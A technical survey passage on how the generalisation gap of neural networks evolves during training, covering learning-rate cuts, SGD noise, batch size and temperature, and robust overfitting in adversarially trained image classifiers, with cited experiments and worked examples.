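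Widely spaced measurements can't show whether the gap grows as a logarithm or a power of T. In the 2017 run by Soudry and colleagues, a logarithmic curve and a power of T with an exponent of 0.24 both pass through the gaps in loss at epochs 50 and 4,000. The two curves differ by only about 0.1 near epoch 450, halfway between those points on a logarithmic scale.

There may be no single law to find. Yang and Chaudhari (2025), in *The Dynamics of Generalization in Deep Learning*, derive an equation for the growth of the gap. They compare a network trained on all n examples with networks trained without one of them, and approximate the gap by the average difference in loss on the missing example. With s for the cumulative learning rate and very small steps, it obeys

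d(gap)/ds = ε(s) − c(s) · gap

The perturbation ε is the total variance of the gradients of individual examples, divided by n − 1. The contraction c measures how strongly training on the shared examples pulls the losses back together. Different behaviour of these two quantities gives different growth laws:

| Perturbation ε | Contraction c | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | None | Proportional to s |
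| Falls as 1/s | None | log s |
| Falls as 1/√s | Falls as 1/s | √s |
| Constant | Constant | Levels off at ε/c |

The third row describes linear regression with as many weights as examples, where Advani and Saxe also found growth of order √s. The last row describes the long run when there are fewer weights than examples. In a network that Yang and Chaudhari trained to separate two classes of MNIST digits, ε and c both fell during training, so the shape of the curve depended on how fast each fell.

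For a network trained by SGD on 1,100 MNIST images, the calculated gap in loss was 0.429 and the measured gap was 0.416. Calculating c requires the same differences in loss that the equation then reproduces, so the calculated gap is not a forecast. The agreement does show that leaving out examples gives a good estimate of the gap.

The gap in error can't exceed 100 percentage points, so it can't grow indefinitely. It can also level off without learning-rate decay. In *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, four VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 at a constant rate of 0.01 settled at similar test accuracies, even though their weights kept moving along different paths. Showing that a learning-rate cut made the gap level off therefore requires a comparison with a constant-rate run.

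## Cutting the learning rate during training

In the training curves of ResNets, training and test error both drop sharply soon after the learning rate is cut, and the generalisation gap may jump before it levels off. If the gap followed the stability bound for convex losses, a tenfold cut would instead make it grow ten times more slowly from that step on.

### Errors before and after a cut

*How Does Learning Rate Decay Help Modern Neural Networks?* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports the test error of a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet with a schedule that cut the learning rate twice in steps. The error was 46.0% before the first cut, 30.7% between the cuts and 24.1% after the second. The generalisation gap grew after the first cut only if the training error fell by more than 15.3 points.

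Whether it falls that far depends on the task. A classifier labels an image correctly if the margin, its score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one, is positive. Suppose, as an invented example, that margins vary between images with a standard deviation of 1 when there is no SGD noise. At the high learning rate, noise in the weights adds a random fluctuation with a standard deviation of 2, and the cut removes it. On a hard task, the average margin is 1.5 for training images and 0.6 for test images. On an easy task, the averages are 2.5 and 1.5.

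| Task | Stage | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Before the cut | 25.1% | 39.4% | 14.3 points |
| Hard | After the cut | 6.7% | 27.4% | 20.7 points |
| Easy | Before the cut | 13.2% | 25.1% | 11.9 points |
| Easy | After the cut | 0.6% | 6.7% | 6.1 points |

The gap rises by 6.4 points on the hard task and falls by almost half on the easy one, although the network has learned nothing new in either case. A jump in the gap when the learning rate is cut therefore does not prove that the network has begun to memorise its training images.

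Published curves can also distort the jump. Many training programs average the training error over an epoch but measure the test error at the end of it. In the first epoch after a cut, the average includes the early steps, when the error was higher, so the curve overstates the training error and understates the gap. Part of the jump therefore appears an epoch late.

### Noise near a minimum

The example assumes that SGD noise keeps both errors up and that a cut removes most of it. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2024), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, calculated the effect of this noise on the training loss near a minimum, where the loss is approximately quadratic. For batches of m examples, with m much smaller than n and a learning rate well below the highest stable one, their formula reduces to

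excess training loss ≈ ηV/(4m)

Here V is the variance of single-example gradients at the minimum, summed over all directions in which the loss is curved. The excess is proportional to the SGD temperature η/m. With V = 1,000 and batches of 128, the excess is about 0.20 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.02 at 0.01.

Noise raises the expected test loss as well as the training loss, because it pushes the weights equally often to either side of the minimum, and the test loss usually curves upwards there too. If the two losses have the same curvature, cutting the learning rate lowers both by the same amount and leaves the gap between them unchanged, as in linear regression.

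The formula also helps explain why the drop is so sudden. In a direction with curvature λ, the surplus noise from the high rate shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(2ηλ) steps. At a new rate of 0.01, this takes 5 steps for a curvature of 10 and 500 steps for a curvature of 0.1. The steep directions therefore settle almost at once, while the flat ones may need several epochs.

SGD can, however, converge at a constant learning rate to a minimum that fits every training example exactly, provided the rate is below the stability threshold. The gradient of each example is zero at such a minimum, so V is zero and the noise disappears. In their 2024 experiments, Mulayoff and Michaeli trained small networks on part of MNIST with squared error, and the training loss fell below 10⁻⁶ without a cut. The convolutional network that Soudry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 in 2017 also reached zero training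 error at a constant rate, in a run of 4,000 epochs. A cut is therefore not always necessary for memorisation, but it may make memorisation happen much sooner. In a long enough run, the gap of a network trained without a cut might catch up with that of a network trained with one.

#### Tests of the noise explanation

If cutting the learning rate works by removing noise, it should do little for gradient descent on the full training set, which has no sampling noise. Kaichao You and colleagues tested this in 2019 with a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10. The final training loss and test accuracy were almost the same no matter when they cut the learning rate. They also found that the largest curvatures of the loss were around 200, so full-batch gradient descent was stable only at rates below about 0.01. Training diverged at slightly higher rates, so there was no useful range of high rates to cut from.

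Larger batches also reduce noise, without lowering the learning rate. In *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Battash and Lindenbaum (2023) trained a 20-layer ResNet for 90 epochs without momentum or weight decay. Validation accuracy reached 66.7% with learning-rate cuts at epochs 30 and 60, 66.4% with batch-size increases at those epochs instead, and 53% with neither change. They conclude that a cut helps mainly by reducing noise, not by making the steps smaller.

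The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of less noise from that of slower movement, because larger batches also mean fewer steps per epoch. If the batch size grows by the same factor as the learning rate would have fallen, the learning rates summed over an epoch's steps are the same in both runs. But slower movement alone is unlikely to raise accuracy by 13 points, so the reduced noise is the more likely reason.

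Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for about 50 epochs, first at a constant learning rate and then with a linear decay to zero. The loss fell slowly at the constant rate and steeply during the decay. They also took two sets of weights from the constant-rate phase and measured the loss along the straight line between them. It was lower in the middle than at the ends, as it would be if the weights were bouncing from one side of a valley to the other. The loss fell all the way along the line from the weights at the start of the decay to those at its end.

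The experiment used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, so its results may not carry over to SGD in every detail. The researchers also stopped training before the network fitted its training images perfectly, to make it comparable with a language model. The results support the noise explanation for the drop in loss, but they do not show how cutting the learning rate affects memorisation.

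You et al. (2019) reject a version of the noise explanation in which cutting the learning rate makes SGD more likely to reach a good minimum. If that version were right, a network at the high rate should still reach the minimum occasionally, so its best accuracy before a cut should match its best accuracy afterwards. In their CIFAR-10 runs, accuracy without a cut levelled off and fluctuated, but never reached that of the runs with cuts.

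This is a good argument if the noise acts in only one or two directions, but not if it acts in many. If 1,000 directions with the same curvature contribute independently to the excess loss, the total fluctuates by only about 4.5% around its average and has a negligible chance of falling close to zero. A network can therefore stay at nearly the same distance from a minimum throughout a constant-rate phase.

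### What a network learns after a cut

Noise may also prevent a network from learning details that appear in only a few examples. You et al. propose that a network learns simple patterns while the learning rate is high, but learns complex ones only after the rate is cut. To test this, they made a dataset of ten classes in which half of the examples contained only simple patterns and the other half only complex ones. Each class had 10 different simple patterns and 100 different complex ones.

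In this 2019 experiment, a wide ResNet quickly learned the simple patterns at the high learning rate. Most of its later improvement came after the cuts, from examples with complex patterns. Networks trained at a lower constant rate also learned more of the complex patterns, so the rate itself mattered, not only the timing of the cut.

The complex patterns in this experiment are also rare. If the patterns within a class are equally common, each complex one appears in a tenth as many examples as each simple one, so it contributes little to the average gradient and noise from the other examples can easily hide it. A peculiarity of one training image is even rarer. The experiment therefore supports the idea that cutting the learning rate lets a network fit finer details, only some of which help on new images.

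Kaichao You and colleagues also tested whether the features a ResNet learns on ImageNet after each learning-rate cut are useful for other datasets. They kept the features fixed and trained only a new classifier on top. In the stage after the first cut, accuracy on the object dataset Caltech-256 rose by 0.37 points for every point gained on ImageNet. After the second cut, it rose by 0.33. For a dataset of sketches, the figures were 0.02 and −0.06. Features learned later were somewhat more specific to ImageNet, but the differences were small, and accuracies on the other datasets may have been approaching their limits.

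A lower learning rate also lets the network enter narrower valleys of the loss. Gradient descent is unstable in any direction where the curvature exceeds 2/η, so cutting the learning rate η tenfold raises this limit tenfold. In 2026, Belloni and colleagues found that the largest curvature rose during the decay phase, and that the weights began to move in directions of higher curvature.

The weight updates were much smaller during the decay than before it, which may be why the gap levels off. It could also level off because the training error is already close to zero, so a flat curve after a cut doesn't show which cause is responsible.

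### Staircase and gradual schedules

In *Stagewise Training Accelerates Convergence of Testing Error Over SGD* (2018), Yuan, Yan and colleagues compared staircase schedules with the 1/t and 1/√t schedules common in proofs. They trained ResNets with 20 and 56 layers, and convolutional networks without shortcuts, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The staircase schedule cut the learning rate tenfold after 40,000 and 60,000 steps. For every schedule, they chose the best starting rate between 0.001 and 1,000.

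Training was slow with both gradual schedules, especially with 1/t. A very high starting rate could in principle offset the 1/t schedule's fast decay, but training then failed to converge. The staircase schedule thus gave better networks, as expected from its much larger cumulative learning rate. The comparison gives little evidence about whether a cut slows the growth of the gap, because it included only schedules that decay.

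They also tried a variant that pulls the weights towards their values at the end of the previous stage. This variant reduced the gap, slowed training slightly, and had the lowest test error. When they also averaged the weights over each stage, the gap shrank further, but training slowed so much that the test error was higher.

Their theory assumes that the training loss F, with lowest value F*, satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for some μ > 0:

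2μ(F(w) − F*) ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖²

This means the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its lowest value. Each stage of their schedule halves the learning rate and doubles the number of steps. For convex losses, each stage halves the upper bound on the excess training loss and adds the same amount, of order L²/(μn), to the stability bound. After each cut, the stability bound grows half as much per step but over twice as many steps, so it grows like log T over a run of T steps.

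In practice, stages usually get shorter rather than longer, as in the 2015 schedule of He and colleagues.

For non-convex losses, the bound of Yuan and colleagues includes the number of steps before the last stage divided by n, the number of training examples. In their CIFAR experiments this term would be 60,000/50,000 = 1.2, which is already more than the largest possible gap for a loss between 0 and 1. The theorem therefore can't explain why their deep networks generalised well.

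#### Changes between cuts

In *On the Convergence of Step Decay Step-Size for Stochastic Optimization*, Wang, Magnússon and Johansson (2021) trained a 100-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-100. A DenseNet is a convolutional network in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers. A staircase schedule gave a lower test loss and a higher test accuracy than a constant rate or the 1/t, 1/√t and exponential schedules. But within each constant-rate phase, test loss and accuracy got worse as training went on. They attribute this to weakening generalisation, and suggest that the timing of the cuts is therefore important.

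If they are right, the gap grows during each phase and a cut in the learning rate interrupts that growth. But test results alone can't establish this, because the training error may have risen too. DenseNets normalise the outputs of their layers, so the overall scale of many weights doesn't affect the network's predictions. Wang and colleagues used weight decay, which can gradually shrink those weights, and a step of the same size then changes their direction more. The effective noise could therefore increase during a phase even at a constant learning rate, which would raise both training and test error.

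The sudden drop seems to matter less than the low rate at the end. In the same 2021 study, with Nesterov momentum, the final test accuracy was 75.7% for staircase decay and 75.3% for smooth exponential decay, a difference well within the margin of error. With AdamW, however, staircase decay was better by 1.7 points.

The timing of a cut may not matter much once progress has stopped. You et al. (2019) trained a ResNet on ImageNet with a rule that cut the learning rate whenever the training loss levelled off. The rule shortened training from 90 to 81 epochs, and accuracy was 75.9% instead of 75.8%.

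*Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) used two versions of CIFAR-100 to test when the decay should begin. It trained an 18-layer ResNet with SGD for five epochs, using a warm-up, a constant phase and a linear decay. With all 100 classes, the best schedule decayed the rate over the last 40% of the training after warm-up. When the task was only to tell animals from everything else, the best schedule started the decay right after warm-up. Harder tasks seem to need more time at the high rate. Five epochs leave little time for memorisation, so this result probably reflects a balance between learning and noise removal rather than the growth of the gap.

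### Comparing runs with and without a cut

The cleanest way to measure the effect of a cut would be to save a network just before it and continue training two copies, one at the lower rate and one at the old rate. The copies would start with the same weights, so any later difference would come from the cut or from the random choices made after it. None of the experiments described here is reported to have used this design.

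The closest comparisons of training with and without decay are the CIFAR-10 runs of You and colleagues and the three runs of Battash and Lindenbaum. In both cases, the runs used the same settings up to the first cut. Separate runs have different weights by then, but the differences average out over many random seeds. A single pair of runs is enough to establish a difference in accuracy as large as the one between 66.7% and 53%, but not a change of a point or two in the gap. You and colleagues focus on training loss and test accuracy, and Battash and Lindenbaum on validation accuracy, so neither comparison measures how the gap changes.

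A branched experiment could also separate the effect of removing noise from that of memorisation. Taking a running average of the uncut copy's weights would remove much of its noise without lowering its learning rate. If this averaged network had about the same training and test errors as the cut copy, the initial jump in the gap would come from the removal of noise. If the cut copy had a clearly lower training error than the averaged network but a similar test error, it would have fitted more details of its training images.

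It would also be useful to compare the copies at the same training error, as well as after the same number of steps. The copy whose learning rate was cut may have a larger gap at a given step only because it has fitted its training set sooner.

### Overfitting after a cut in adversarial training

In ordinary image classification, test error usually stays low after a cut. Adversarial training is a harder case. It aims to make a network robust to small changes in its input, chosen by an attacker to cause mistakes. Instead of the ordinary loss, it minimises the highest loss that such a change δ can cause:

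minimise over w: Σᵢ max f(w; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

Here the maximum is over all changes δ below a chosen size. Finding the worst δ exactly is too difficult, so training approximates it by taking several gradient steps on the image. The robust error is the error on images altered in this way.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with learning-rate cuts at epochs 100 and 150. Its robust test error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training while the robust training loss kept falling, so the gap grew despite the lower learning rate.

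They found the same pattern, which they call "robust overfitting", on four datasets. The table shows the lowest and final robust test errors from their 2020 experiments, which used two types of attack. One could change each pixel value by up to a fixed amount, and the other could change the whole image by up to a fixed Euclidean distance.

| Dataset | Pixel limit: lowest | Pixel limit: final | Distance limit: lowest | Distance limit: final |
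|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% | 45.6% | 25.2% | 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 56.8% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% | 63.0% | 94.8% |

The lowest errors are slightly understated, because Rice and colleagues used the test set to pick the best point of each run. This bias can't explain increases of 5 to 30 points.

Networks also overfit when the learning rate falls gradually, so the suddenness of the cut is not the cause. Rice and colleagues tried smoother schedules, which smoothed the error curves but did not prevent overfitting, and the lowest robust test errors were higher than with the staircase schedule. In 2023, *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* reported severe overfitting after about epoch 130 with both cosine and linear decay.

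*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) explains this overfitting as a loss of balance between the network and the attacker. Some patterns in an image help predict its class but are so faint that a small change can erase or imitate them. The attacker adds faint patterns of the wrong classes to training images. The network can memorise these misleading patterns only at a low learning rate, and doing so harms its predictions on new images. This fits the 2019 finding that networks learn rarer patterns after a cut, except that in adversarial training more of those patterns are harmful.

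Robust overfitting can occur without a cut, however. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that wide ResNets with weak weight decay began to overfit soon after epoch 45, before the first cut at epoch 100. Making the cuts at epochs 40 and 45 instead gave these networks the same accuracy on unaltered images as networks with stronger weight decay. Their robust accuracy was still lower, so an early cut can't replace weight decay.

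The simplest remedy is to stop training soon after the first cut. With early stopping, Rice and colleagues' basic method matched TRADES, a more elaborate form of adversarial training with a published robust error of 43.4%. TRADES also depended on early stopping. When Rice and colleagues reran it, its robust test error was 44.1% at best and 50.6% at the end of training. Weight penalties and stronger data augmentation reduced overfitting to varying degrees, but none alone did better than early stopping. Training with additional unlabelled images did better at some epochs, but the test error then varied widely from one epoch to the next.

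*Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) varied the strength of weight decay in a wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with a cosine schedule. Stronger weight decay reduced robust overfitting but also raised the loss on the altered training images. Part of the reduction in the gap therefore came from fitting the training set less closely.

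## High learning rates and the gap at the end of training

A higher learning rate can make the generalisation gap grow faster but leave it smaller at the end of training. In 2016, Hardt and colleagues found that halving the rate roughly halved the gap after the same number of steps. But when training continues until both losses level off, networks that started at a higher rate often finish with a smaller gap, provided the rate was not too high.

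### Temperature and the final gap

In 2022, for *Studying Generalization Through Data Averaging*, Carlos Gomez-Uribe trained a ResNet with 2.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10, using many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Each run shuffled all 60,000 images and drew a new training set of 50,000. The main runs used momentum and a cosine schedule. Plotted against the SGD temperature T′, here the initial learning rate divided by the batch size, the results fell close to a single curve:

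gap in loss ≈ a/T′ + b

where a and b are positive constants. The same form also fitted the gap in accuracy.

The training loss was about a hundredth of the test loss, so the gap and the test loss were almost equal. Both fell as the temperature rose, until the test loss reached its minimum near T′ = 0.0002, or a learning rate of about 0.026 for batches of 128. At higher temperatures the test results got worse again, and the networks eventually stopped fitting all their training images.

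The cosine schedule brings the temperature to zero by the end of every run, so noise in the final steps can't explain the differences. The higher temperature earlier in training must have led the networks to different solutions.

Runs at lower temperatures trained for more epochs, but not enough to match the cumulative learning rate of runs at higher temperatures. A run at T′ = 0.0002 took 300 epochs. A run at a tenth of that temperature took 975, but would have needed 3,000 to reach the same total. So up to the best temperature, runs with a higher cumulative learning rate had a smaller generalisation gap, whereas the stability bound for convex losses grows in proportion to the cumulative rate.

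The pattern depends on the training method. Plain SGD at a constant learning rate also did best at an intermediate temperature, though the best temperature may have been higher for smaller batches. With momentum at a constant learning rate, results for different batch sizes no longer fell on one curve, and test results seemed to worsen as soon as temperature increased.

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) gives more recent results for batches of 128. On MNIST, test accuracy was highest (98.5%) at a learning rate of 0.05. On CIFAR-10, it was 80.7% at 0.01 but only 60.9% at 0.1. These figures come from a single random seed, and the CIFAR-10 network with a rate of 0.1 may simply have been badly trained.

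### Why noise can reduce the gap

Gomez-Uribe starts from an exact formula. Let ρ(w | S) be the probability density that training on dataset S ends at parameters w, and F(w; S) the training loss there. The expected training loss is the average of ρF over training sets, summed over all w. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance. For the test loss the covariance is zero, because ρ doesn't depend on the test set. Subtracting gives

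expected gap = −∫ Cov(ρ(w | S), F(w; S)) dw

with the covariance taken over random draws of S. The gap is large if training tends to end at parameters that happen to have a low loss on the particular training set. Like Efron's formula for squared error, this one holds for any training method.

Suppose training can end at only two settings, A and B, both with a test loss of 0.5. A has a training loss of 0.4 on half of all training sets and 0.6 on the other half, while B always has 0.5. A method that always picks the setting with the lower training loss has an average training loss of 0.45, so the gap between its test and training loss is 0.05. If noise makes it pick that setting only 75% of the time, the gap is 0.025.

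In this example, noise shrinks the gap only by raising the training loss. In the ResNets, the test loss fell too, so the noise must also have led training to parameters that are better on average.

To predict the effect of temperature, Gomez-Uribe approximates SGD by a continuous random process and assumes that it has reached a steady state, in which the distribution of the parameters no longer changes. That distribution has the form

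ρ(w | S) ∝ exp(−2v(w; S)/T′ − r(w; S))

If the gradient noise is about equally strong in all directions, v resembles the training loss. The function r accounts for noise that varies with w. At a low temperature, ρ depends strongly on v and therefore on chance features of the training set. At a very high temperature, ρ hardly favours low losses, so the test loss should be best at an intermediate temperature. When the relevant covariance is small, the approximation gives a gap with one term proportional to 1/T′ and others that don't contain T′ explicitly.

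This does not fully derive a/T′ + b. Networks that fit their training sets perfectly have a large covariance, not a small one, and Gomez-Uribe describes the formula as only "inspired" by the theory. The steady state also assumes plain SGD at a constant learning rate, but the formula fitted runs with momentum and a cosine schedule very well. The good fit is therefore an empirical result for one architecture on one dataset.

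### Training longer at a high rate

Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry had already argued in *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) that networks benefit from a long period at a high rate. They trained a 44-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and measured how far its weights moved from their starting point. During the initial high-rate phase, this distance grew like log t, where t is the number of steps. With logarithmic growth, the distance only doubles between 1,000 steps and a million. The distance covered by a random walk on a flat surface grows like √t, so it would increase about 32-fold over the same interval.

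They model the weights as a particle on a random landscape. To travel a distance d, the particle has to cross barriers whose height grows like d^(α/2), and the time needed to cross a barrier is exponential in its height. The distance after t steps is therefore of order

(log t)^(2/α)

which matches the measurements if α = 2. They checked this value by computing the ResNet's loss at random points around its initial weights, and the spread of the losses did grow in proportion to distance, as α = 2 requires. But those points lay in random directions, so they may say little about the regions that SGD passes through.

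If wide minima generalise better and lie far from the initial weights, a network needs many steps at a high learning rate to reach one. The usual practice is to cut the rate when validation error stops improving. Hoffer and colleagues kept the rate high beyond that point and cut it later, which substantially improved final accuracy. A schedule that slows the growth of the gap early in training may therefore produce a worse network, and this can't be predicted from the validation curve before the cut.

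The logarithmic growth is weak evidence for the barriers, because the weights of Soudry and colleagues' linear classifier also grow like log t even though it has no barriers to cross. The classifier's margin keeps improving slowly long after the training error reaches zero, which may be another reason longer training helps.

### Large batches and the number of steps

Hoffer and colleagues used their theory to try to improve the poorer test results of large batches. They compared batches of 4,096 with batches of 128, or 256 for a wide ResNet, and made three changes. First, they multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of batch sizes, which keeps the random part of each update about the same size. Then they changed batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and variance over the batch, so that it calculated these over groups of 128 images. Finally,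 they lengthened the training schedule so that large-batch runs took as many steps as small-batch ones. The table shows validation accuracy from these 2017 experiments, with each change added to the ones before it.

| Network and dataset | Small batch | Large batch | Higher rate | Normalisation in groups | Same number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-44, CIFAR-10 | 92.8% | 86.1% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 93.1% |
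| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.3% | 51.5% | 57.4% | 57.5% | 63.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.7% | 68.2% | 69.1% | 71.2% | 73.6% |

The shortfall disappeared when the large-batch run took as many steps as the small-batch run. For the ResNet-44, this meant training for 32 times as many epochs, and the SGD temperature was 5.7 times lower than in the small-batch run. Temperature alone therefore does not determine how well a network generalises.

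Training for more steps did not bring the test accuracy of very large batches up to that of smaller ones. In *The Limit of the Batch Size*, Yang You, Yuhui Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. After 90 epochs, test accuracy was 75.9% with batches of 256 and 76.7% with batches of about 32,000. With batches of 819,200, it was about 19% after 90 epochs, or 141 steps. It rose to around 70% after 1,200 epochs but hardly improved between 3,000 and 10,000, peaking at 71.8%. Using the full training set at every step gave at most 71.1% within 15,000 epochs. After the same number of steps, full-batch training could reach a lower training loss than batches of 32,000 and still have a lower test accuracy.

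This doesn't quite test the rule of equal steps, because the run with batches of 256 took about 450,000 steps, while 10,000 epochs with batches of 819,200 take fewer than 16,000. But the run with batches of 32,000 did better than either in only about 3,500 steps, so a shortage of steps can't be the whole explanation.

Yang You and colleagues object to the random-walk theory partly because networks that had travelled the same distance ended at very different minima, which shows that distance does not guarantee a good minimum. They also argue that larger batches strengthen the systematic part of each update relative to the noise, so training may not behave like a random walk.

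Temperature partly explains this. To keep it constant, the learning rate must rise in proportion to the batch size, by a factor of 3,200 between batches of 256 and 819,200. Training becomes unstable well before the learning rate rises that far. In 2019, Kaichao You and colleagues found a learning-rate limit of about 0.01 for full-batch training on CIFAR-10. This corresponds to a temperature of 2 × 10⁻⁷, a thousandth of the best value in Gomez-Uribe's runs.

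However, the formula a/T′ + b can't hold at such low temperatures. Its first term would be a thousand times larger, but in 2020 Yang You and colleagues reached a best full-batch accuracy of 92.6% on CIFAR-10, only 1.3 points below their small-batch result.

### Which patterns a network learns first

Li, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 at initial learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01. The network that started at 0.01 had better training and validation accuracy until the first learning-rate cut at epoch 60. After the cut, the network that started at 0.1 had better validation accuracy.

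The explanation involves two kinds of pattern. One is noisy but simple, so a linear classifier can use it, but only after seeing many examples. The other comes in a few fixed forms that are easy to memorise but need a non-linear classifier. Suppose 20% of the training examples contain only the noisy pattern, 20% contain only the memorisable one, and 60% contain both.

At a low learning rate, the network quickly memorises the fixed forms. It then classifies the 60% of examples with both patterns confidently, so their gradients almost vanish and it learns little about the noisy pattern from them. It has to learn that pattern from the 20% of examples that have only the noisy pattern. At a high rate, noise keeps changing which hidden units are active, so the network can't keep the precise arrangement it needs to memorise the fixed forms. It learns the noisy pattern from all 80% of the examples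 that contain it, and learns the fixed forms after the rate is cut.

For a two-layer network with Gaussian noise added to the gradients, Li and colleagues prove that this difference in learning order affects the test error. If a small fraction p of the examples contain only the noisy pattern, the test error is at least of order p with the low rate, and at most of order p^(3/2), up to logarithmic factors, with a high rate that is later cut. The low-rate network has the higher test error even though its training loss is at least as low.

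They also tested the idea on images in 2019. They added a small, easily memorised patch to 64% of the CIFAR-10 training images, replaced another 16% with the patch alone and left 20% unchanged. A network trained at a low learning rate learned the patch almost at once, and its accuracy on unmodified images was 70%, compared with about 83% when it trained on the original dataset. A network trained at a high learning rate did not learn the patch until they cut the rate.

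In a separate test on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, adding noise before each activation layer and reducing it during training raised the low-rate network's validation accuracy by 4.72%. In 2020, Yang You and colleagues added Gaussian noise to networks trained with very large batches but did not see a similar improvement.

Later work supports a benefit from high learning rates but complicates the account of what networks learn first. In *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at a fixed learning rate and then at a low one. They kept the overall size of the weights constant so that the effective learning rate would not drift.

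The best starting learning rates lay in a narrow range just above the convergence threshold, which is the highest constant rate at which the network still fits its training set. Cutting the rate from that range produced better networks than any constant rate below the threshold, and the exact value of the new rate hardly mattered. A cut brought no benefit if the starting rate was below the threshold. When the starting rate was far above it, a single cut produced worse networks, but lowering the rate gradually corrected this. The results were much the same for a ResNet trained with ordinary momentum, weight decay and data augmentation.

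To see what the networks had learned, Sadrtdinov and colleagues filtered the test images to keep only coarse, medium or fine detail. Networks trained at rates in the best range relied mainly on medium detail, which is especially useful for recognising objects. Networks trained at low rates used all three about equally, slightly favouring coarse detail and background colour. So a high rate doesn't simply make a network learn the easiest patterns first.

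*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (2022) likewise reports that high learning rates led an 18-layer ResNet to rely on fewer features. When the network was trained with full-batch gradient descent, it did not become similarly sparse and its test loss did not improve, which suggests that sampling noise is necessary.

In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025), high learning rates made networks rely more on features that define a class and less on those that just happen to occur with it in the training set. Networks can also become too selective. *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) varied not the learning rate but how strongly VGG networks and ResNets adapt their features during training, and test results were best at an intermediate strength.

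### Four ways to compare learning rates

In linear regression, raising the learning rate moderately moves the average weights along the same path at a different speed, so we use it as a baseline. The table shows how raising a constant learning rate changes the generalisation gap in linear regression, with the inputs and batch size fixed, and what is known about neural networks.

| Networks compared at | Gap at the higher rate, linear regression | Gap at the higher rate, neural networks |
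|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | Wider | Wider in the 2016 experiments |
| Equal cumulative learning rate | Same | Little direct evidence |
| Equal training loss | Slightly wider | Narrower in a constructed example; unclear for image classifiers |
| Convergence | Same | Often narrower, up to a best temperature |

The narrower gap never appears in linear regression, so it must depend on something that linear regression lacks. In a deep network, the learning rate can change which solution training reaches, as well as how quickly training reaches it.

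#### Equal steps

Networks trained with the same batch size for the same number of steps have used each image equally often. The one with the higher learning rate has usually fit the training data better by then, which may be the only reason its gap is wider. Training the 2016 networks to convergence at several learning rates would show whether higher rates eventually give smaller gaps, but no published experiment described here does this.

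#### Equal cumulative learning rate

Comparing networks at equal cumulative learning rates removes the difference in speed and leaves the effects of noise and step size. If the batch size rises in proportion to the learning rate, the temperature is also equal, and under Gomez-Uribe's approximation plain SGD should produce nearly the same distribution of networks.

Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, compared networks this way, and those with higher rates did as well as or better than the others on test data. They explain how step size can matter without any noise. Take a network with h linear hidden units, one training example with input 1 and label 0, and squared error. Its output f and the curvature λ of the loss change at each step to

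f(1 − ηλ + η²f²/h) and λ + (ηf²/h)(ηλ − 4)

For a wide network and a rate below 2/λ, the output shrinks towards zero and the curvature hardly changes. At a rate between 2/λ and 4/λ, the output at first grows at every step. Once f² is comparable to h, the second formula shows that the curvature falls until it drops below 2/η, and training then converges to a flatter minimum than at the lower rate.

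Whether flatter minima explain better test results is still disputed, and test accuracy alone doesn't give the gap.

#### Equal training loss

A network can have a smaller gap only because it fits its training set less well, as happens in an extreme form in the "Fourth Quadrant" model of Ranade and Sahai. Comparing networks at equal training loss rules this out, and the gap in loss then ranks them in the same order as their test loss. However, a network trained at a high constant learning rate may never reach the chosen training loss unless the rate is cut, so the comparison often involves different schedules.

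Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) used this design on a large scale in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN until each reached a set cross-entropy, varying seven settings that included the learning rate and the batch size. Their main aim was to find which of 40 measures predict the gap. Sharpness predicted it best overall, and gradient noise was also informative. These results make an effect of the learning rate plausible but do not establish its size. The most direct evidence is still Li and colleagues' theorem, which concerns an artificial dataset.

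#### Convergence

Runs compared at convergence may differ in number of steps and cumulative learning rate, but further training would change them little. If their training losses are close to zero, they are also nearly equal. Gomez-Uribe's runs are the clearest example, but they cover only one ResNet on CIFAR-10.

Other studies are hard to combine with these. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) lists stopping rules, the scaling of the learning rate with batch size, warm-up and normalisation among the choices that complicate the literature on large batches. Validation error can also level off before a high learning rate stops helping, as Hoffer and colleagues found.
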